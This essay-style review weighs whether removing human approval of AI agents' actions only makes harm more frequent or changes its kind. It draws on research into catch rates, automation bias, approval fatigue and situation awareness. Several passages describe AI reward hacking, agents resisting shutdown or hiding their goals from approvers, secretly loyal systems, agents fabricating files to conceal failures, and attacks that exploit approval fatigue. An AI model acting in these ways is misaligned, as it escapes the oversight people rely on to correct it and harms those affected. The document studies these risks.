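Removing the weak reviewer from a run of 200 actions adds about two percentage points to the chance of harm, while tripling the length of a run with no reviewer adds 27. Letting the agent take 16% more actions under the weak reviewer would raise the chance of harm as much as removing the reviewer and keeping the run at its original length. Under the strong reviewer, an agent could take nearly eight times as many actions as under the weak one before reaching the same chance of harm.

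The chance of at least one harm differs from the average number of harms, which is np(1 − c). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a chatbot that receives a million queries a day and answers each harmfully with probability one in a million. It averages one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have several and others none. The two figures are close only when both are small. For a company running thousands of agents, some harm is nearly certain, so the average is more useful.

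### Removing approval increases the volume

Removing approval changes n as well as c. An agent that must wait for a person's approval stops whenever that person is in a meeting or asleep. Without that wait, it can work through the night, as Nuro's research agents do, and one person can run several agents at once. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a Nuro engineer says he usually has three or four sessions open in parallel. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that only about 7% of chats under its automated reviewer interrupt the user at all.

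It is hard to say how much n grows. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Most of that could come from removing the prompts themselves, since a job of 200 actions is interrupted less often if nobody has to approve each one. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for merging. But one pull request might take ten actions or a thousand, and the people who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive. Both figures suggest that agents do more when they wait less, but neither measures the number of actions.

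Some of the extra volume also replaces work that people would have done, and people make mistakes too. If a developer cleaning up forty branches by hand would have deleted "billing-fix" one time in fifty, an agent that deletes it one time in a hundred reduces the harm, with or without an approver. More capable models may also lower p. Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But p would have to fall by two-thirds to cancel out a tripling of n.

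*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest field evidence on rate and volume. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) rose 1.4 times per developer, but all pull requests rose 1.8 times per developer, so the share of work that was undone fell slightly.

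This is roughly what the frequency view predicts when volume rises and automated review replaces human review, with a steady or falling rate and a higher count. But the finding concerns the review of finished code, not the approval of an agent's individual actions. Counting reverts also leaves out defects that nobody has noticed yet, and He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

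### Testing the assumptions

The formula gives every action the same probability of harm, which is wrong, since reading a file is safer than dropping a database table. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) let the probability differ from query to query and find that the few most dangerous queries often account for much of the risk. Suppose 199 of the agent's 200 actions are harmless and one has a 20% chance of doing harm. The average is still 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a harm rises only from 18.1% to 20%. A checkpoint at that one action, with a catch rate of 89%, would bring the risk down to 2.2% without anyone reviewing the other 199. The frequency view therefore still holds when risk is uneven, and the case for requiring approval for fewer actions is stronger, provided somebody can identify the dangerous ones in advance.

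The error rate p is hard to measure because it also depends on how the user words the request. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They studied chatbot answers, and agents may be more or less sensitive to wording. An error rate measured on "delete stale branches" may be a poor guide to the rate on "tidy up the repo".

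The assumption that errors are independent fails more seriously, because an agent that takes "old" to mean "no changes in ninety days" applies the same misreading to every branch. In 1,000 runs of 200 actions each, independent errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 200 harmful actions spread over about 181 runs. Shared errors could put all 200 in one run. The average is the same in both cases, so if losses simply add up, the total loss is the same and only its distribution across runs differs.

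Losses that happen together can do more harm than the same losses happening separately. Losing a database and its backup at once is much worse than losing each on a different day with time to replace it. George Gerchow of IANS points out that the agent at PocketOS deleted the data through an interface that also held the backups. A person approving each action can also prevent more harm than the formula accounts for, because someone who notices the first wrong deletion is likely to stop the whole run and prevent the later ones. When errors are shared, removing the approver can therefore turn one small loss into a large one, which a catch rate for single actions doesn't measure.

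In Anthropic's test, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Applying 17% to the first 50 actions and 5% to the other 150 raises the chance of a harm in the worked example from 15.9% to 16.8%. More work can also reduce review across an organization. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations and finds that human comments per thousand lines of code have fallen for both AI-written and other pull requests. It also finds that the human review rate is a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Fewer comments could mean less attention or cleaner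 code.

None of this contradicts the view that removing approval only makes harm more frequent. A reviewer's catch rate can't fall below zero, so fatigue can at worst return the risk to 18.1%, its level without a reviewer, unless the reviewer's presence makes everyone else less careful.

The severity of harms matters more than their frequency. Rabanser and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Removing approval increases frequency alone only if average severity stays the same, and it might not, because reviewers may be better at spotting some harms than others. Suppose one harm in a hundred does as much damage as the other 99 together. A reviewer who stops only that one catches 1% of harms but prevents half the damage. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an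 agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

Anthropic has weak evidence against the idea that human approvers are especially good at stopping the worst actions. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a production-level harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, and the gap ran in the same direction at every severity level it tested. The evidence is weak because users choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even when the approvers are doing well. The comparison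 also can't show how severe harms would be without any review, because auto mode has an automated reviewer.

Speed is another reason to expect worse harm. A primer from the Social Science Research Council argues that because agents act quickly across many systems, a small mistake can cascade through a workflow. Ordinary software can cause cascades too. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, compares cascades caused by agents to the 2012 incident at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system placed incorrect trades. But this precedent doesn't show that removing approval only makes harm more frequent, because accidents can also become larger, even if every one of them has a precedent.

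The view assumes that each harm is visible in a single action, and it could fail altogether if that assumption is wrong. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, an attacker has a model collect public information about a company's employees and write a persuasive email. Each step is innocent on its own, and the harm lies in how the attacker combines them. For such a harm p is zero at every step, so the formula gives a risk of zero however large n becomes, and better estimates of p or c would not correct that. An approver who sees one step at a time would probably allow them all too, so the example is as much a problem for defenders of action-by-action approval as for those who would remove it.

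## The view that removing approval changes what kind of harm occurs

Some researchers expect that removing approval will change the kind of harm that occurs, because an agent acting without approval can do things no approver would have allowed, or cause harm that nobody chose or knew about. If so, counting accidents won't be enough. Companies can respond to more deleted databases with more of the backups and access limits they already use, but those precautions may not cover new kinds of harm.

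Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, before coding agents were common. They name four characteristics that make a system more agentic: reaching goals without instructions on how, affecting the world without a person in between, behaving as if it had a measurable objective, and making decisions that build on one another over a long period. Only the second, which they call "directness of impact", concerns the human checkpoint. They expect harms that are slow and spread across society, and some that nobody has identified yet.

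Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. This differs from running without approval, since a coding agent can write new code while a developer allows or refuses each command. They sort the risks into those present at every level of autonomy, those that autonomy amplifies, and those that come with offsetting benefits. The scheme has no category for risks that exist only once human approval is removed. They class safety as an amplified risk, although they warn of "new risks" when safe operations combine. Their paper therefore supports the claim that more autonomy brings more risk better than it supports the claim that removing approval changes the kind of harm.

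Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with the worst case. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they think people could permanently lose control of highly capable agents, with consequences as severe as human extinction.

Several 2026 works restate parts of the case. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the legal and technical means of halting agents, describes AI risk as moving from information to operations and the physical world. According to *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating the ethics of agents, the risk of an agent deceiving outsiders to complete a task "has no parallel in passive AI systems". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people must supervise agents while the agents are running, because reviewing only an agent's output doesn't reliably catch its errors.

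### Three tests for a change in kind

One test is whether removing approval allows a harm that a competent approver would never have let through, however many actions they reviewed. A competent approver is a skilled person who pays ordinary attention and still makes mistakes. Such a person will occasionally approve deleting a branch called "billing-fix", because nothing in the name shows that a colleague needs it. Losing that branch is therefore a kind of harm that already happens with approval in place. The same person would never approve publishing the company's customer records to make a software test pass, so that would be a new kind of harm.

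Someone who holds the frequency view would be formally correct to describe this as only a drop in the catch rate for one type of action, from 100% to zero, when the approver leaves. But the change from never to sometimes matters a great deal for planning, because few teams prepare to recover from something their approvers have always refused.

Another test is whether the chain of causes between the request and the harm no longer includes a person who could refuse. Every unreviewed action meets this test, including an overnight deletion of "billing-fix". Meeting the test shows that the harm came about differently, but a further argument is needed to show why the difference matters to anyone.

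The last test is whether removing approval makes the worst outcomes more severe, not just more common. Bengio and colleagues keep likelihood and severity separate because, they warn, people tend to dismiss unlikely events even when the consequences would be extreme. The two are easy to confuse because more accidents will produce a more severe worst case even if nothing else has changed. If one accident in a thousand is ruinous, a company with ten accidents will probably never see a ruinous one, while one with five thousand almost certainly will. Comparing severity fairly means checking whether the range of possible losses has grown for the same number of actions.

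### A harmful answer needs someone to act on it

*The Law of Stop* uses a small mistake to illustrate the difference between answers and actions. A chatbot that invents a fact misinforms its user, while an agent that misremembers a file's location deletes the wrong file. The agent's mistake takes effect at once, but the chatbot's spreads only if somebody believes it and acts on it, and that person may notice the problem first.

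But reading an answer gives little protection when the answer harms the reader. *The Law of Stop* concedes that answers already do real damage, citing a series of wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) compares five classes of AI system and finds that only chatbots built on language models have strong links to every category of harm it considers, including harm to relationships. Agents weren't one of the five classes, so the comparison can't show whether they are worse than chatbots.

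A person can also turn a question-answering system into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues describe, by asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. If that person follows every instruction, their presence adds very little protection.

The more serious objection is that ordinary software already acts without approval. Chan and colleagues accept that their concerns overlap with long-standing work on automated decisions. They also point out that many factory robots are highly autonomous but affect only the product they are making.

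The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MIDAS) shows how much harm ordinary software can do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used it to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and charged them with fraud. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No person took part in any of these steps. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer was involved. The state eventually reversed 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million.

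These figures fit the frequency view quite well. Human reviewers let through a great many false accusations, and the error rate roughly doubled without a reviewer. The reviewers may not account for that whole gap, because the cases they saw may have differed from the rest.

Chan and colleagues answer that agents differ from earlier automated systems because nobody specifies how they should do the task. Somebody wrote the rules MIDAS followed, even if badly, and a developer can read a branch-deleting script before running it. But an agent asked to "tidy up the repository" chooses its own rule during the run. If it also acts without approval, nobody has agreed to the rule or to any of the resulting deletions.

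So the argument survives as a claim about how harm comes about. It doesn't show that the harm itself is new or more severe.

### Harmless steps can combine into harm

Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. Each recommendation is only a price for one home, so none need look alarming. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warned in 2025 that an AI agent's seemingly safe operations could combine in ways that are hard to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor also give the example of a phishing email assembled from innocent requests.

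As with the phishing email, approving each step would probably not prevent the harm. A property manager who must approve each rent sees the flat and the proposed figure, but cannot see what the algorithm recommends to thousands of other landlords. Removing this approval would do little to make the city-wide harm more likely. Chan and colleagues themselves observe that analysing a single decision is probably not enough to understand a long series of them.

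However, an approver who follows the whole run can remember earlier steps. Suppose an agent preparing a software demonstration copies last month's customer orders into a private folder to give the demonstration realistic data. Twenty actions later, it asks to make the folder public so the demonstration can load its files. Copying data between private folders may be harmless, and many demonstration folders are public. A developer who approved the copying might remember what the folder contains and refuse to publish it, while someone who saw only the later prompt would probably click "allow".

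Approving a plan doesn't solve this if the agent chooses the folder afterwards. Following a run closely is also hard. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) note that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users have to keep track of the plan, the current state and everything the agent has already done.

The argument therefore works only where the approver knew enough about the run to recognise that its steps were harmful in combination. In those cases, removing the approver allows harm that a competent person would have stopped. Where approvers see only isolated prompts, or where the harm builds up across many organizations, combined harm is a problem with or without the checkpoint.

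### Harm that nobody intended or knew of

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their operators, describes a hypothetical company that tells an agent to reduce customer cancellations. The agent discovers that aggressive, guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people. Nobody at the company wanted this, and they may not find out until a customer complains.

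Agents tend to do this when they pursue a measure that only partly captures what people want. Chan and colleagues describe a system trained to score points in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. It left the course and drove in circles indefinitely, collecting a high score without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. The retention agent does something similar, since cancellations fall as the company asked.

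Unintended harm is not new, and Michigan presumably didn't mean to accuse innocent people. Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour from an ordinary bug, but a customer who receives abusive messages has little reason to care which caused them. It matters more whether anyone at the company saw the messages before they went out.

An approver might let the first guilt-tripping message through as ordinary marketing, but a competent one wouldn't approve the tenth to a customer who had asked the company to stop. If the approver did, the company would be harassing the customer knowingly, because someone there had seen the message and chosen to send it. Without approval, the harm can continue for weeks without anyone at the company choosing it.

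This view also supports a weaker version of *EEFA*'s claim that deception by agents has no parallel in passive systems. The claim is too strong as stated, because a chatbot can draft a lie for a person to send. But the person can read the draft, and if they recognise the lie and send it anyway, they have decided to deceive someone. An agent that sends its own messages can mislead a supplier or a customer without any person having made that decision. The false statement and the financial loss may be the same in both cases, but with the agent there is no longer a person who might refuse to lie.

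Bengio and colleagues extend the argument to much more capable agents. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so an agent with ordinary goals and no hostility towards people might come to resist shutdown. A sufficiently powerful one could remove people's ability to stop it. The worst outcomes would then be worse than any of the database deletions recorded so far.

But it isn't clear how much of that risk comes from removing approval. Bengio and colleagues link its likelihood and severity to the agent's capabilities and computing power. They also argue that an agent weaker than humans would have reason to hide its goals. If it did, it could offer an approver harmless-looking actions until it no longer needed permission. Even a system confined to an isolated computer might cause harm through the people operating it. Their safeguard for agents is another AI with no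 goals of its own, which estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and can block it.

Early evidence for such goals was also limited. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which further training through trial and reward made language models more likely to express a wish to avoid shutdown or gain wealth. They caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. The catastrophic version of the argument is therefore mainly a reason not to build certain agents, and only secondarily a reason to require permission prompts. The modest version, which still holds, is that removing approval allows serious harm to continue unseen when a competent person reading the same messages would have stopped it.

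### The person who might refuse an order

Some harmful orders are deliberate rather than mistaken, and the only protection against them is that someone else refuses to carry them out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, describes such refusal as a limit on governments. Soldiers, police and intelligence officers can refuse orders, individually or as whole organizations, and automating their work would weaken that check. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies the same reasoning to coups, which traditionally require many conspirators. A small group with highly advanced AI might be able to stage one without them.

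A soldier who refuses to carry out an order they believe is genuine is doing something different from catching an error. In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the mistake. Those people were checking facts, which the filter model can count as a catch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems controlling dangerous weapons could leave room for human disobedience. It suggests that countries might even be safer if they insisted that their adversaries keep human control.

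Someone attempting a coup needs many people to cooperate, and a minority who refuse may be enough to stop it. Human conscience is an uncertain safeguard, since plenty of soldiers have obeyed terrible orders, but replacing all the people whose cooperation is needed with AI systems that obey would remove it.

The usual reply is that developers can build AI systems that refuse too. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) discusses "rebel agents" that decline harmful orders and explain why. It sketches a two-level system in which one level ranks possible actions and the other checks them against a set of norms. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) accepts that AI systems aren't generally considered moral agents, but notes that designers can still have them follow guidelines that require refusal.

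Anthropic has tried to do this with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models and which it uses in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage comparing Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If training worked reliably, such a model could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript.

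The weakness is that the developer controls what the model will refuse. A comment from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that the 2023 constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the new one doesn't explicitly mention "human rights", although some of its standards overlap with them. The edit shows that one company can revise the principles for every copy of a model at once, whereas nobody can revise the consciences of all the soldiers in an army that way.

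Developers could also corrupt the model deliberately. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises a warning by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that people could build AI systems secretly loyal to one actor. A few compromised systems could then supply an entire AI workforce. The three writers consider leaders within AI projects the greatest danger. Training a model to refuse is therefore a more convincing protection against its users than against whoever controls the training.

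The argument about conscience meets all three tests. A conscientious approver would refuse to have protesters shot however often the order came, automation can remove everyone able to refuse, and making it easier to seize power makes the worst outcomes worse. But the argument applies to very little of what coding agents do today. A developer who turns off her own permission prompts isn't removing someone who might refuse her orders, because she was the one approving them. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) note that approval by users blurs the line between user and overseer.

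When an agent takes over the work of colleagues who might have objected, those colleagues are no longer part of the process, even if every permission prompt is still on. Conscience remains a safeguard only if someone other than the requester can refuse, such as a second engineer who must approve any change to a live system and is free to say no.

### What an approver does besides catching errors

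The filter model gives the approver a single job. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for people in a loop, and correcting errors is only part of one of them. People can also take over when a system fails, justify its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, answer for the outcome, slow the process down and connect the system to its users. Two less admirable roles are showing that somebody has done something about a problem and being kept in the loop mainly to preserve a job. A regulator may want a person involved even if that makes the system less accurate.

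Justification matters after the harm as well as before it. When the colleague returns from leave and asks why "billing-fix" is gone, a developer who approved the deletion can tell her what he thought he was doing. An agent can also give an explanation, but Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 paper cites research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

Human explanations can be equally hollow. Crootof and colleagues warn that a reviewer who doesn't understand a system's recommendation may only rationalise it afterwards. They also cite an experiment by Martin and Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though it mattered far more whether the data had been collected for that decision or came from a third party.

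Slowing a system down can prevent harm even when the approver has poor judgment. Crootof and colleagues give the example of requiring human approval for individual trades to reduce the risks of high-frequency trading. Each of forty permission prompts creates a pause in which somebody might notice that the clean-up has gone wrong. But a developer could create a much longer pause without a human approver by using a thirty-day archive.

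An approver can also answer for the result, which gives an injured person someone to question. Crootof and colleagues think this role can be legitimate if the approver has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. If the approver lacks these, the organization may be keeping a person in the loop mainly to take the blame.

The argument from dignity departs most clearly from the filter model. Some legal writers, especially in Europe, hold that letting a machine make a significant decision about someone treats that person as an object. On this view, using MIDAS to accuse people of fraud wronged even those who had committed it, because no human considered their cases. The filter formula can't represent this harm because it counts harmful actions that get past a reviewer. Here the accusation is accurate, and the harm is that nobody reviewed it.

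Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar quoted by Crootof and colleagues, calls this idea "neo-Luddite". Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which the person matters because they can consider individual circumstances and let people contest a decision. A proper appeal to a human after the decision could provide much of that, if it came before the agency took anyone's wages. Both versions apply far more strongly to agents that decide about people's benefits or jobs than to agents that tidy up code.

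## The view that human approval was already failing

Switching off permission prompts removes protection only if someone was reading them. Some researchers think approvers often stop checking properly well before anyone turns the prompts off. On this view, the decisive change comes when a developer starts clicking "allow" on long lists of branches to delete without reading the names. If "billing-fix" is on one of those lists, the developer's approval no longer protects it, and skipping the prompt would only delete it a few seconds sooner.

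This decline is hard to see from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can properly review, and warns that it can begin long before any failure gets through. Until an agent proposes something harmful, a company with an inattentive approver has the same safety record as one with a careful approver.

### The irony of automation

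The argument is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, mainly monitoring the system and taking over when something went wrong. The operator got little practice at running the plant but had to take over when it was hardest to control.

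Bainbridge describes how operators' abilities fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the process or the correction is at fault. Knowledge that people rarely use becomes harder to recall, and those who never ran the plant by hand may never acquire it. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to find out, but someone answering a sudden alarm has to act without that knowledge.

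Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people monitoring a display where little happened couldn't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Asking them to keep a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the job, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

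A permission prompt solves part of the monitoring problem, because the developer doesn't have to watch for when a decision is needed. But she still has to know the repository well enough to answer it. If agents have done most of the work there for six months, she may not remember why "billing-fix" exists.

Later researchers named this difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It can affect even someone who approves every action, because they may have lost situation awareness, meaning they no longer notice or understand what is going on around the decision. A 1995 experiment tested the idea by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The experimenters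 thought the most likely cause was the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving information.

Aviation has examples with far higher stakes. SA Technologies, a company that specialises in situation awareness, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they chose the instruction themselves but misunderstood what the automation would do with it. A developer who approves a clean-up rule without realising which branches it covers makes a similar mistake.

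### Too much trust and too many prompts

People can also fail as approvers even when they have the skill and information to do well. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect a rested person answering the first prompt of the day. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own, and a permission prompt always shows the agent's answer first.

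Approval fatigue, by contrast, builds up with repetition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, identify it as a core vulnerability. It also describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks exploiting these weaknesses. An attacker could keep triggering approval requests until the user stops reading them, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

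These problems call for different remedies. A developer who answers three prompts a day instead of three hundred should have less approval fatigue. But she will also see less of the agent's work, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that she will be less prepared for those three. Reducing the number of prompts probably helps most when the developer keeps doing some of the work herself.

### How overseeing an agent can make people worse at it

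*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies these older findings to agents. Mitchell and colleagues summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They think current agents require more attention than people can give and weaken the abilities people need to supervise them.

Approval is difficult partly because the user wants the agent to finish her task but is also supposed to notice when it should stop. Approving an action brings the task closer to completion, while refusing it takes more of her time. A plant operator who only monitors doesn't face this conflict in the same form.

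The second job is already hard when the agent works faster than she can follow. To judge a request properly, she may also need to see the exact instructions the agent gave its tools and its exchanges with other parts of the system, some of which can change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, may be practically impossible to answer.

Over time, the user may also lose the skills that would help her, because delegating work leaves fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider another explanation. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about people learning a new task, who may never become good enough to supervise it. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper writes that when call centres hand routine work to AI agents, junior staff don't learn the processes they need to handle the difficult cases the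 agents pass to them.

The evidence for this long-term decline is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, including initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with it. But writing an essay with a chatbot differs from approving an agent's actions. The personal accounts they cite include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Mitchell and colleagues make a plausible case that supervising agents will have the same effect, but they don't describe a study that followed people as they supervised agents for months.

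Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make agents harder to supervise. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by whether users approve of the results. When a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, the developer counts that approval as a success. Further training then favours confident summaries and simplified, easily skimmed plans. The next user has less information to judge the plan by and approves it even faster.

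This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval replaces correct, well-checked work as the target. That would be a form of reward hacking. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect might also learn to confine its failures to those areas. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but they present the full loop only as a possibility. The loop depends on developers using hurried approvals in training without checking them against a better measure.

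### When a nominal overseer makes a bad system acceptable

People rely on human approvers, as Green (2022) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, so an approver who catches nothing can do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. By oversight he means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision or prediction, much like a human checkpoint. For example, a judge may decide whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

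Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Yet the policies make the algorithms easier to adopt. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". An agency can therefore add a human reviewer and adopt a system that might otherwise have met more resistance. If the reviewer almost always agrees with the algorithm, the public gets "a false sense of security", and the blame for errors can fall on junior staff.

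An ineffective checkpoint can leave a company less safe than having no checkpoint, which is a separate harm from missed errors. Suppose a company gives an agent the credentials for its production database only because an engineer will approve every command. If the engineer approves everything, the company has taken a risk it would have refused without an approver. In the filter arithmetic, which counts only missed errors, an exhausted approver is at worst equivalent to no approver.

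Green opposes removing human oversight from government algorithms, because that would leave governments dependent on autonomous systems. His argument therefore doesn't support the company removing its checkpoint so that managers see the risk clearly. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision, adding a person wouldn't make it acceptable.

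### How well the older evidence applies to agents

Much of the evidence comes from settings such as cockpits and industrial plants, where operators may have seconds to respond, while a coding agent's permission prompt normally waits for the developer. The 1995 navigation experiment found slower decisions, but delay matters much less if the agent can do nothing until the user answers. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Her points about fading knowledge apply to coding agents better than her points about sudden emergencies.

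Laboratory findings may not even describe the industries they were meant for. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critic of the field that models based on how people process information may not match what operators do in complex systems. They also think teamwork and trust affect the result. Green's evidence concerns people who receive an algorithm's advice about a decision, often one about someone else's life, while a developer chooses the task and can change the instructions.

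More direct evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a mistake that caused an automatic check to fail, and in two it made a mistake that passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants reviewed code rather than approving actions, so the experiment tests their attention and judgment but not permission prompts.

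Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the compulsory check, but often by rerunning an example or asking the agent whether its own code was right. One task required a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the total should have been zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the mistake in 35 cases, but failed to understand it in five of them.

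A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It fits the idea that a run of good work makes people less careful, which would be a serious problem with agents that are usually right.

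Other results complicate the claim that approval was already failing. Participants fixed 28% of hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had performed. They may have learned what kind of mistake to expect, but over one session, practice with feedback didn't make them worse. Stronger programmers also did better, with the advanced group fixing 57% and the beginners 17%, although there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results support the concern about losing programming skill, but they don't show that agents cause the loss.

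The rates also varied by task, from 8% on the hardest to 75% on the easiest, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Real approvers may do better or worse than these figures. But a person who fixes 39% of hidden mistakes still provides protection that would be lost if nobody checked. The claim that the decisive change comes before anyone removes approval is convincing only where people have nearly stopped catching mistakes.

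*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is less pessimistic, describing oversight as changing form rather than disappearing. But it relies on Anthropic's usage data, and the interruptions in that data are weak evidence that users still catch dangerous actions.

### Repairing checkpoints, reducing them or limiting agents

Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign oversight around what people can do. Some proposals would slow the user down at important moments. In the branch clean-up, the developer might write down which branches she expects to keep before seeing the agent's list. The agent could then show all its proposed deletions together and ask what assumption her approval rests on. Other proposals concern the employer, who could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI. The employer could also assign the approval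 to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick "yes", and drop productivity targets that discourage careful review.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the overseer notices. If the extra care people take after a failure really fades after one correct task, an employer might have to plant errors often. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. These tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Users may dislike designs that make them think harder, even when they reduce overreliance.

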